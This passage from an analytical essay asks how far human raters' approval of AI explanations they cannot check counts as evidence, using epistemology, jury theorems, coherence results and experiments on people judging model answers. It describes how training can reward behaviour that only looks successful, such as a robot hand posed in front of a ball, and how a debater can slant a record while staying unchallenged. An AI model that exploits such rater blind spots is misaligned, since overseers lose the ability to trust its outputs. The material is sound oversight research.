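Relying on others is not in itself a failing. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number. He argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, or even being able to understand it, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layperson may depend on a second person's opinion of the expert, and so on, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

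A hospital might rely on a rater's approval of a model's explanation, assuming that the rater had good reasons to approve it. If the rater's only reason was that the explanation sounded right, the hospital is really relying on the model, and the rater's approval adds no evidence.

Hardwig thinks a rational layperson usually shouldn't make up their own mind on a question that experts have studied. People who insist on doing so on every question end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". If the school-leaver defers to the model, their approval repeats what the model wrote, and if they don't, they are using the kind of judgement Hardwig warns against. Experiments would have to show whether such judgements are still right more often than chance, but Hardwig's defence of trust doesn't cover them.

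His defence also assumes that laypeople can identify the experts. He says they can catch a few obvious frauds by asking good questions, but "rational deference becomes impossible" if they have no way to tell who the experts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He considers a novice facing two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of bias, and their track records. A rater who sees one anonymous explanation has only some of the arguments and a general warning about bias.

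Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument "esoteric" if the novice can't establish its truth, and "exoteric" if the novice can. Statements about the structure of N₂O₃ are esoteric for the school-leaver, who can still check whether the explanation lists all eight compounds and counts the bridged ones correctly. A rater can catch mistakes in the exoteric statements, but the argument is no stronger than the esoteric premises it depends on.

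Goldman adds that novices can sometimes learn from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Raters lack this evidence, because a single explanation has no opponent and two responses shown side by side don't answer each other. A quick, smooth delivery is a much weaker sign of knowledge, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have it without knowing the subject. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it. Training on ratings in effect rewards manner too.

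Agreement from others helps only under a condition that Goldman states exactly. Let $H$ be the claim that the answer is right, $X$ the event that one source endorses it, and $Y$ the event that a second source does too. The strength of the combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y \mid X \text{ and not } H)}.$$

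The last fraction measures what the second source adds. If a guru's disciple believes whatever the guru believes, both terms of the fraction are 1 and the disciple adds nothing. A disciple who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

Goldman had human experts in mind, but we can treat the model as the first source and the rater as the second. The last fraction is then the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, meaning how much likelier the rater is to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A strict rater's acceptance may therefore be no better evidence than a credulous rater's. A rater who rejects 60% of a model's answers shows good judgement only if they reject wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

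A rater who doesn't know which model wrote the text can't look up its credentials, such as its scores on chemistry tests. Even a high score wouldn't show that the model was right about this compound.

As an example of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Raters can similarly know that developers train models to produce what raters approve. That is a good reason to be less impressed by a persuasive explanation, but it applies to right and wrong explanations alike, so it doesn't help raters tell them apart.

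Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge today will be easy for anyone to judge later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly has shown their expertise to people who couldn't have made them. Raters can't build up a record like this for an anonymous model whose answers they see once, but the designers of the task can, because they know which model wrote each response and can pay chemists to establish the answers.

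### Seeking evidence, suspending judgement and admitting ignorance

It seems fair to ask raters who can't verify an answer to look for evidence within their reach, suspend judgement if it runs out, and say when a question is beyond their competence. But if the task has no "cannot assess" option and raters must enter a score to move on, they may have no way to record that they suspended judgement.

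The rater can still look for evidence in the time allowed, but that may not settle the question, as Alston's cases of blameless people with bad grounds suggest.

Suspending judgement is harder, because a rater with no opinion still has to enter a number. A 3 for correctness, the middle of the scale, means that the response is partly correct, which the rater has no more reason to believe than that it is perfect. If ten school-leavers who have no idea all enter a 3, the average is the same as if ten chemists had judged the response partly correct. In a comparison, calling two responses equally good is also a judgement, and a reward model trained on it will learn to score them alike.

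Raters can admit ignorance if there is a box for comments. The school-leaver might give a 5 and write, "I couldn't check whether these compounds have other structures." This comment is honest and useful to anyone who reads it, but the usual reward model learns from the scores, so the comment doesn't affect training unless the designers arrange to use it.

Some raters describe the limits of their knowledge when researchers ask them to. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. The workers first considered how their ethnicity, gender and abilities had affected their lives. They then rated each advertisement, marked the passages that had influenced them, and explained how their background affected their judgement. The researchers call this process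 "reflexive annotating". They interviewed five of the workers afterwards.

Several workers wrote down what they couldn't know. One wrote, "I don't have first-hand understanding of disability challenges", and added that she tended to overlook those needs. Another had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection she saw that its requirement for native English speakers might exclude fluent bilingual people. In an ordinary task, her first rating would have gone into the data without that objection.

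The exercise had drawbacks. Workers took 32 minutes on average, some found it upsetting to revisit painful memories, and some gave answers as short as "Women", which the researchers interpret as a choice to withdraw from a demanding task. The study had no comparison group, and there are no reference answers for fairness, so it can't show whether reflection makes ratings more accurate. It does suggest that at least some raters will disclose their limits if the task gives them a place to do it.

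It is also easier to know that you lack experience of disability than to know that N₂O₃ has a second structure. The school-leaver might be sure there was nothing left to check. Raters will therefore use a "cannot assess" option only when they notice their own ignorance. In the earlier example, raters accepted 63 of 70 right answers and 18 of 30 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose the option leads them to withdraw a third of their acceptances, in the same proportion for right and wrong answers. They now accept 42 right answers (60%) and 12 wrong ones (40%), and the ratio is still 1.5. If they instead withdrew 21 acceptances of right answers and 12 of wrong ones, they would accept 60% and 20%, and the ratio would double to 3. The option makes an acceptance better evidence only if raters feel uncertain more often when the model is wrong. Even if they don't, as in the first case, the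 option would keep 27 unsupported approvals out of the data.

### Which duties pass to the designers

If people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, raters can't have a duty to withhold a score that the task requires. The task's designers can remove the requirement, so it makes sense for the duty to pass to them. They can add a "cannot assess" option and pay raters the same for using it as for giving a score. They can send items that raters can't assess to someone who can check them, as Sarah's laboratory does with difficult results. If they still require a score, they can record whether the rater could check the answer, and keep that record with the score when they merge or publish the ratings.

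Designers also have to find out how often raters approve wrong answers, which no individual rater can do. They should tell users what the scores mean, since "our raters approved 81% of responses" will mislead people who assume the raters could tell whether those responses were correct.

Raters still have a duty not to invent a justification, claim a degree they don't hold, or write that they checked something when they didn't, because nobody has to do these things. They could also refuse the work altogether, but they would lose income and the company would probably give the item to someone else.

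### Reasons to believe and reasons to submit

A rater may have good reasons to enter a 5 that are not evidence that the answer is correct, the most obvious being pay. Suppose a task pays the same fee however long it takes, and that looking up all eight compounds takes 20 minutes, while reading the explanation and approving it takes two. A rater who looks them up earns a tenth as much per hour as one who only reads and approves.

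A bonus for matching other raters can give someone who knows the right answer a reason to approve a wrong one. Suppose a chemist spots the missing structure of N₂O₃ but thinks there is an 80% chance that most other raters will enter a 5. If the bonus is £1, a 5 is worth 80 pence on average and any other score at most 20. The company would see higher agreement and might mistake it for better quality. Arzberger and colleagues observe that crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk encourage high throughput and consensus over reflection.

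We can tell the two kinds of reason apart by imagining that the user finds out about them. A hospital would trust the rating of 5 more if it learned that the rater had looked up every compound, and less if it learned that the rater wanted the bonus.

Raters can be paid in a way that encourages accuracy. A bonus for agreeing with answers that chemists had already established would give raters a reason to look things up. The incentive would extend to other questions only if raters couldn't tell which ones had established answers. But a bonus wouldn't give the school-leaver the means to check answers they can't check now.

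### Three things a rating might be for

Companies also differ over what they want raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three models of the rater's role and divides one of them, the evidence model, by whether the evidence concerns facts or people's opinions.

| Model | What the rater tries to report | Who should rate | What a 5 can tell others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would say | People who judge as the designers do | The designers would probably approve |
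| Evidence about facts | Whether the claim is true | People with relevant knowledge | The claim is probably true |
| Evidence about opinions | What a community thinks | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | The community would probably approve |
| Authority | What the system should do | A random or representative group | The group has chosen this |

Coyne finds all three in published work. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, is mostly an example of extension. The researchers state that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their hiring tests was whether a rater agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In another paper that year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne reads this as treating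 ratings as evidence. Jury learning belongs to the authority model, because developers choose which groups of people determine the result, and in what proportions.

The models differ in the kind of reason a rating gives the designers. A rating used as evidence gives them a reason to believe something, from which they may infer what to do. A rating with authority directly gives them a reason to act, whether or not the raters have found the right answer. Coyne compares raters with this authority to a "mini-legislature".

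Only evidence about facts can certify that an explanation leads people to the truth. A group with authority could decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer (one of Coyne's examples), but it couldn't decide who won or how many compounds have a bridging oxo group. Under the extension model, a rating of 5 conveys the designers' opinion, which is no evidence about N₂O₃ if they know no chemistry. Coyne allows that designers may want raters to find the truth rather than copy their views, and says they should then choose raters for their ability to find it, which again requires competence.

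The philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to juries, whose verdicts we have reason to accept both because they tend to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random. A panel of raters could also be both reliable and randomly chosen. Random selection would make the panel fair, but its verdict would be evidence only if the panel had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

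Coyne assigns the question of whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine to the evidence model, because he thinks designers know no more about it than raters do. That is a reason for designers not to overrule the raters, but not a reason to believe them. Coyne gives the missing condition elsewhere, when he says that evidence on factual matters typically requires first-hand knowledge, testimony, expertise or some similar credential. A pharmacist's rating of 5 meets that condition, but a school-leaver's doesn't unless they got the dose from a source they have good reason to trust.

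The school-leaver is, however, well qualified to report whether school-leavers find an explanation clear. The same person can give good evidence about whether an explanation is plausible but poor evidence about whether it is true. Coyne quotes an instruction from the InstructGPT project that asked raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and argues that it leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. He proposes having different raters assess each quality, with separate instructions. Chemists could rate the bridging-oxo explanation for correctness, and school-leavers could rate it for clarity. This would cost more and would not help with questions that no available expert can answer.

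The choice of model also affects who is responsible for mistakes. Designers who treat ratings as their own extended judgement keep the responsibility, whereas those who treat ratings as evidence can say that they had good reason to trust the raters and not to interfere. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters as independent but keeps much of the control over their judgements, so that the raters appear responsible for mistakes that are mostly the company's fault. A company can also shift blame unfairly without controlling its raters. If it presents school-leavers' scores as expert checks on medical doses, it can't fairly blame the school-leavers when a dose is wrong.

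## What mathematics says about agreement, coherence and partial checks

One school-leaver's approval may be weak evidence that an answer is right, but a company can ask several people to rate the same response, and a rater can look for contradictions or check a few details. Mathematicians and philosophers have worked out conditions under which these steps strengthen the evidence, and some of the conditions are hard to meet when all the raters read the same explanation.

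### Many raters, one explanation

The best-known argument for asking more people is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose every juror has the same chance, above one half, of voting for the truth, and the votes are independent given the truth. Then the chance that the majority is right tends to 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority of an eleven-person jury is right 92% of the time.

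Independence here means that if we know the defendant is guilty, learning how ten jurors voted doesn't help us predict the eleventh's vote. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries rarely meet this condition. An innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene can mislead all the jurors together. If we knew a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, we would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

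In Dietrich and List's model of jury voting, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. They imagine an ideal observer who makes the best possible use of the evidence but doesn't know the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with this observer, and the jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence are independent. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the observer, who is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

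The evidence raters share is the explanation, what they all learned at school, and what they find with the same search engine. Suppose explanations mislead in 20% of cases, and raters judge the answer correctly 80% of the time when the explanation isn't misleading and 30% when it is. A single rater is then right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the time, like the jurors above, but a majority of such raters does much worse than Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

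| Number of raters | Majority right, if votes were independent | Majority right, with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

Eleven raters do slightly better than the limit because a small group sometimes gets a misleading case right by luck. A large group almost never does, so adding raters beyond about thirteen makes the majority slightly less accurate.

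If explanations mislead equally often for right and wrong answers, a very large panel accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. For the model that is right 70% of the time, about 90% of accepted answers will then be right. The hospital that wanted 95% needed a ratio of about 8, which these raters cannot reach by majority vote, however many there are.

Dietrich and List prove something similar about guilt "beyond any reasonable doubt". If jurors read every body of evidence equally well, even a unanimous vote by an enormous jury supports a conviction no more strongly than the ideal observer's opinion would. If they read some evidence better than others, the size of the majority can reveal more. In our example, about 80% of raters accept a right answer with a sound explanation, and about 70% accept a wrong answer with a misleading one. A company could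 tell the two apart if it had thousands of ratings per answer and a record of which acceptance rates had gone with right and wrong answers among those it had checked. It couldn't with the three to five ratings that Wang and colleagues collected for each pair.

Earlier researchers had studied juries with opinion leaders or dominant schools of thought. They usually found that such influences slow the majority's approach to certainty but don't prevent it, as long as the votes aren't too closely correlated. When jurors share the same evidence, however, the limit of the majority's accuracy falls below certainty. High agreement between raters, which companies often use as a measure of quality, also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a misleading explanation can produce it too.

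Only new evidence can raise the limit. Dietrich and List contrast the courtroom with a case where Condorcet's theorem might apply, in which each juror views the crime scene from a different position and finds a separate clue. A company could imitate this by sending raters to different reference works. For the bridging-oxo question, one rater who finds a page showing both structures of N₂O₃ is more useful than a hundred who reread the explanation.

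### Whether statements that fit together are more likely to be true

Raters who can't check an explanation against the world can still check whether its parts agree. The bridging-oxo explanation would pass this test, because it describes one structure for each compound and counts the bridges correctly. But a chemist could write an equally consistent explanation for "six", and the two answers can't both be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this problem the "alternative systems objection" to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together.

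Coherentists often reply with an example about witnesses. If several unreliable people independently tell the same detailed story about a crime, we may become confident in the story even though we wouldn't have believed any of them alone. *Against Coherence*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on a book by the philosopher Erik Olsson, explains that this works only if each witness has at least some credibility. If a witness's word doesn't make what they say any more probable, adding more such witnesses doesn't help.

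Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, asks whether greater coherence always makes the truth more probable when the witnesses are credible and independent. Philosophers have proposed several ways to measure coherence. One, from Tomoji Shogenji, compares the probability that two statements are both true with what it would be if they were unrelated:

$$C(A, B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A) \times P(B)}.$$

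Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that two statements are both true by the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a robbery. If two witnesses both say "Steve did it", the coherence of their statements is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", it is 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3), or about 3.3. The first pair scores higher because the agreement is more specific. Another measure divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability that at least one is, and it gives both pairs a score of 1 because the witnesses in each pair agree completely.

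Olsson supposes that each witness is either completely reliable, with probability $r$, or completely unreliable. A reliable witness always tells the truth. An unreliable one makes the statement with probability $h$ whether or not it is true, where $h$ is how probable the statement was before anyone spoke. Once both witnesses have made the statement, its probability is

$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}.$$

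| Chance that each witness is reliable | Probability that "Steve did it" is true | Probability that "Steve, Martin or David did it" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

The specific story is more probable when the witnesses have a good chance of being reliable, and less probable when they don't. But a measure of coherence depends only on the content of the statements, so it must rank the two pairs in the same order in both rows. If it ranks either pair higher, it will be wrong in one row, and equal scores don't show which pair is more probable. Olsson proves more generally that any measure that distinguishes between pairs of matching reports will sometimes give the higher score to the less probable pair, even if the witnesses' reliability is the same in both cases.

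Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a related result in 2003. As Olsson describes it, they compared two sets of three different reports, with both sets equally probable beforehand, and showed that the sources' reliability determined which set ended up more probable. They concluded that some sets can't be ranked for coherence, and proposed a partial ranking for the rest. Olsson objects that their example alone still allows a complete ranking in which the two sets tie.

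Raters are in a worse position than these theorems assume. One model wrote every sentence of the explanation, so the sentences are not independent reports. Olsson notes that agreement has no effect on the probability of truth when witnesses have "fudged their story into agreement". A model trained to write convincing text will tend to produce sentences that agree. A rater who has checked only for consistency can't conclude that the more coherent of two explanations probably has the right answer without evidence about the model, such as a record of its right answers coming with more coherent explanations than its wrong ones.

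The theorems allow such a record, and consistency checks can still catch errors, because at least one of two contradictory statements must be false. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and only 10 of its explanations, all for wrong answers, contradict themselves. A rater who rejects only those 10 accepts all the right answers and 20 of the 30 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If developers then train the model to stop contradicting itself without making its answers more accurate, the rater will accept everything and the ratio will fall to 1.

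Coherence might also be a better sign that sources are reliable than that their claims are true. *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (Olsson and Schubert, 2007) considers the connection between coherence and reliability. In the robbery example, suppose each witness starts with a 50% chance of being reliable. Agreement on "Steve did it" raises this to 85%, and agreement on the vaguer statement raises it to 68%. If they start at 10%, the figures are 17% and 12%, so the more specific agreement is better evidence of reliability in both cases. But this again depends on the witnesses having spoken independently, and the sentences of a single explanation aren't independent of one another.

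### Rewarding what looks like success

Some raters see only part of what they are rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be holding it.

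Training on such feedback can make the problem worse. Suppose the robot succeeds in 50% of attempts when it tries to grasp the ball, but looks successful in 80% of attempts when it just holds its hand in front of the ball. If evaluators approve every attempt that looks successful, the second method gets more approval, and training makes the robot use it more often. A second camera might help, but having more people watch the same video would not, for the reason Dietrich and List give.

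Lang and Forré also consider evaluators in the school-leaver's position, such as someone who can read a whole attempted proof but can't judge whether it is correct.

They propose to work out what evaluators believed they were seeing, and to interpret the feedback in that light. In a simplified version of their notation, let $R_i$ be how much an evaluator values some feature $i$ of the robot's behaviour, $a_i$ how far that feature was really present, and $b_i$ how far the evaluator believed it was present. Then

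$$\text{true value} = \sum_i a_i R_i, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_i b_i R_i.$$

If an evaluator gives 10 points to a robot hand that is only in front of the ball, ordinary training treats that behaviour as worth 10. But if we know that the evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball ($b = 1$), we can infer that grasping is worth 10. Since the hand did not grasp the ball ($a = 0$), what it did is worth nothing.

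Sometimes evaluators' feedback doesn't determine their values. Suppose evaluators also want the ball to stay undamaged, and always believe that a ball in the robot's grasp is undamaged. Then we can infer from a score of 10 only what the two features are worth together, and we can't work out how to score a grasp that crushes the ball. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs vary enough between observations to cover, in a precise mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can actually occur.

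Their work is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to build a broader description that would include the true beliefs as a special case.

This remedy is mainly useful for finding out what people want, and we already know that the company and the rater want the count of bridged compounds to be correct. To correct the school-leaver's rating, the company would have to know whether "five" is correct, just as the robot's trainers would have to know where the hand really was. The designers of a simulation can look up the hand's position, but no one can look up an answer that no expert knows.

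### Small checks with known odds

People with limited knowledge can sometimes get much further by checking details. Computer scientists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a powerful "prover" that nobody trusts tries to convince a weak "verifier" that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions chosen so that a false claim is likely to be exposed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this idea to human verifiers, who make mistakes. They prove that a person can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level $\delta$, such as 5%, under these conditions:

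1. The claim is definitely true or false, and it doesn't change during the review.
2. For every check that counts as evidence, there is a known limit $q$, below 1, on the chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. The limit has to hold whatever the model writes and whatever happened in earlier rounds.
3. The person does each check correctly with a probability of at least $c$, again whatever the model writes.
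4. The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/(1 - c(1-q))$, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim only if the score reaches $1/\delta$.

In the proof, the score behaves like a gambler's money. When the claim is false, each check is a bet at fair or unfavourable odds that either multiplies the money or loses all of it. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. With $\delta$ at 5%, the score has to reach 20 for a claim to be accepted, so a false claim also has at most a 1 in 20 chance of acceptance. The model can't improve that chance by adapting its answers, because the limits in conditions 2 and 3 already allow for this.

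Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. One requirement might be that a speaker, Lee, can attend both her sessions. If the records show her keynote running from 10:00 to 10:30 and her panel from 10:15 to 10:45, anyone who compares the times will see the conflict, however well the model defends the schedule.

Suppose a schedule breaks one of 20 requirements. In each round the organizer picks a requirement at random, possibly one already checked, and compares it with the records. Each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the fault, so the chance that the schedule passes $n$ checks in a row is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at 59 checks. If the organizer misses the fault one time in five even when checking the broken requirement, each check finds it only 4% of the time, and it takes 74 checks to get below 5%.

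| Claim under review | Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Passed checks needed for $\delta$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule, 1 of 20 requirements broken, no mistakes | 5% | 59 |
| The same, but the organizer misses 1 fault in 5 | 4% | 74 |
| The same with no mistakes, but half the checks follow hunches | 2.5% | 119 |
| Schedule, 1 of 100 broken, checks done correctly 90% of the time | 0.9% | 332 |
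| Product of two matrices, no mistakes | 50% | 5 |

In the row with hunches, the organizer uses half the checks to follow up entries that look suspicious. Nobody knows how often these checks will find a fault, so the calculation assumes that they never do.

The schedule also shows that random checks can be inefficient, since an organizer who never makes mistakes could instead go through all 20 requirements once. Random checks save work when any false claim would fail many of the possible checks, as in the last row of the table. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers), $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. A verifier can choose a random column $t$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$, which takes far less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. Even if only one number in $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

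A long review also gives true claims more chances to be wrongly rejected. An organizer who never misses a real fault, but mistakenly sees one in 1% of sound requirements, would approve only 55% of sound schedules after 59 checks and send back the other 45%. Approval would still be good evidence that a schedule is sound, with a likelihood ratio of at least 0.55 / 0.05 = 11.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on people, so nobody knows what values of $c$ real raters would achieve. They report simulations in which one AI model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. The questioner didn't follow the prescribed checks or keep a score, so the theorem doesn't cover these conversations, but they show how much the value of ordinary questioning can vary. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.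 Haiku accepted, unchanged, 67% of Sonnet's initially right answers and 15% of its initially wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On a harder set from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.8, so acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence that an answer was wrong.

### Explanations that offer no such checks

The schedule suits this method because the organizer can list every requirement before asking the model anything, and can compare each one with records that the model didn't produce. Most explanations lack such a list, such records, or both.

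Suppose the school-leaver picks sentences from the bridging-oxo explanation at random and looks each one up. The sentence about N₂O₃ may pass every time because it describes a real structure, and checking it won't reveal that the explanation omits the other one. Picking compounds at random from the list of eight would be better, but without a complete reference work the school-leaver has no chance of finding the fault even when they pick N₂O₃. Then $c$ is zero for the one check that matters, and passing it adds nothing to the score.

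A good average score can hide such failures, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such a score is not evidence for the limit their theorem requires. That limit must hold even if the model presents accurate information in a way that makes the check harder.

Explanations of how a model reached its answer offer no such checks either, because raters have no record of the model's computation. Zhang and colleagues also exclude matters of taste, contested judgements, claims whose evidence is unavailable, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. For a question that no expert can answer yet, the method could work if a false answer had consequences that somebody could check, as a false matrix product does. Whether a false answer has such consequences depends on the question, however convincing the explanation is.

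A successful review covers only the claim that was checked. If the organizer's records list the wrong room, the schedule can pass every check and still send people to the wrong place.

### A correct verdict with a slanted picture

Another way to help a weak judge is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, raise a problem that remains even if the judge always reaches the right verdict. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater can prove this with true evidence chosen to also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge wasn't asked about the cause, and the opponent may have no reason to contest it.

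They prove a version of this for a mathematical model of debate. One debater makes a long series of estimates, and an opponent can challenge any estimate that is too far from the truth. If the debater shifts every estimate slightly in the same direction, the opponent can't successfully challenge any of them, and the verdict hardly changes. But the small shifts add up over many rounds, just as a coin's slight bias becomes noticeable after thousands of tosses. The record can then convey a good deal about a second question that was never discussed. Holland and colleagues show that letting the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds can limit this, though it gives the judge more work.

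The theorems are about how much information the record contains, and they don't show that it would mislead human judges. But the bridge example also applies to ratings. A rater who correctly approves the answer "the bridge is unsafe" has certified only that answer. Someone who reads the approved explanation may also believe that the maintenance crew was at fault, which the rater never checked.

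## Experiments in which people judge explanations they cannot check

The acceptance rates in most of the examples so far were invented. Researchers have measured real ones by showing people answers already known to be right or wrong and recording which they accepted. Few of the participants were professional raters, and most had only a few minutes for each answer. But they did much the same job, which was to read an answer, with or without an explanation, and judge it without being able to work it out themselves.

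### School-leavers and entrance-exam problems

Palod and colleagues gave each of their school-leavers eight JEE-Advanced problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, with no "don't know" option. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, so they had a reason to look for mistakes.

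The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups, which saw different things:

- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's reasoning trace, the long working text that the model writes before it answers
- the answer and a short summary of the trace, written by another model
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, written by a second DeepSeek model that the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct
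- the answer and arguments for and against it, also written by that second model

| What people saw | All answers accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 1.24 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 1.28 |
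| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 1.38 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 1.44 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct. The last two columns are not the researchers' own figures. They follow by arithmetic from the precision and recall, given that half the answers were right. (Another table in the paper gives false acceptance rates that differ from these by about a point.)

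Approval was weak evidence in every group. If a model is right 70% of the time, a ratio of 1.28 means 75% of the answers people approve will be right, and a ratio of 1.44 raises this only to 77%. The hospital that wanted 95% needed a ratio of about 8.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures only partly support this. People who saw either one accepted more answers than people who saw the answer alone, and most of the extra answers they accepted were right. Traces raised acceptance by 15 points for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, and one-sided explanations raised it by 14 and 5. Both therefore made approval slightly better evidence that an answer was right. People who saw traces were also as accurate as people who saw arguments for and against. The researchers write that only arguments for and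 against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but their figures show that summaries did too, by a small margin.

These differences are too uncertain to show with much confidence which kind of explanation is best, though all five ratios were far below 8. Each group made about 200 judgements, half of them on right answers and half on wrong ones. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 1.5 with the answer alone, and from about 1.1 to 1.9 with arguments for and against. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and everyone saw four of the same problems.

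Before showing participants R1's answer, the researchers asked whether they could solve the problem themselves. When people said they knew the solution immediately, 80% of their judgements were correct with the answer alone, and no kind of explanation improved on that. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they were correct 47% of the time with the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with a summary or with arguments for and against, and 59% with a trace. When they read a one-sided explanation of such a problem, 54% of the answers they accepted were wrong. These subgroups are smaller still, so the ranking of the explanation types could easily change in another experiment.

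### The explanations people found helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked whether the reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes to 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of arguments for and against, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. One-sided explanations had the highest false acceptance rate, though, and traces were one of the two kinds with the highest accuracy. The one-sided explanations were also a poor guide to how R1 reached its answers, because a different model wrote them afterwards from the question and the answer.

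The published percentages imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.06. When they didn't, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.3. But people answered the question about helpfulness last, and those who have just accepted an answer may think better of the reasoning behind it, so the difference may not mean that a helpful trace stops people noticing errors.

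A company that collected only the helpfulness ratings would have learned little about correctness. People rated 62% of the traces for right answers as helpful, and 51% of the traces for wrong answers. A "helpful" rating is therefore slightly weaker evidence of correctness than the yes-or-no judgements.

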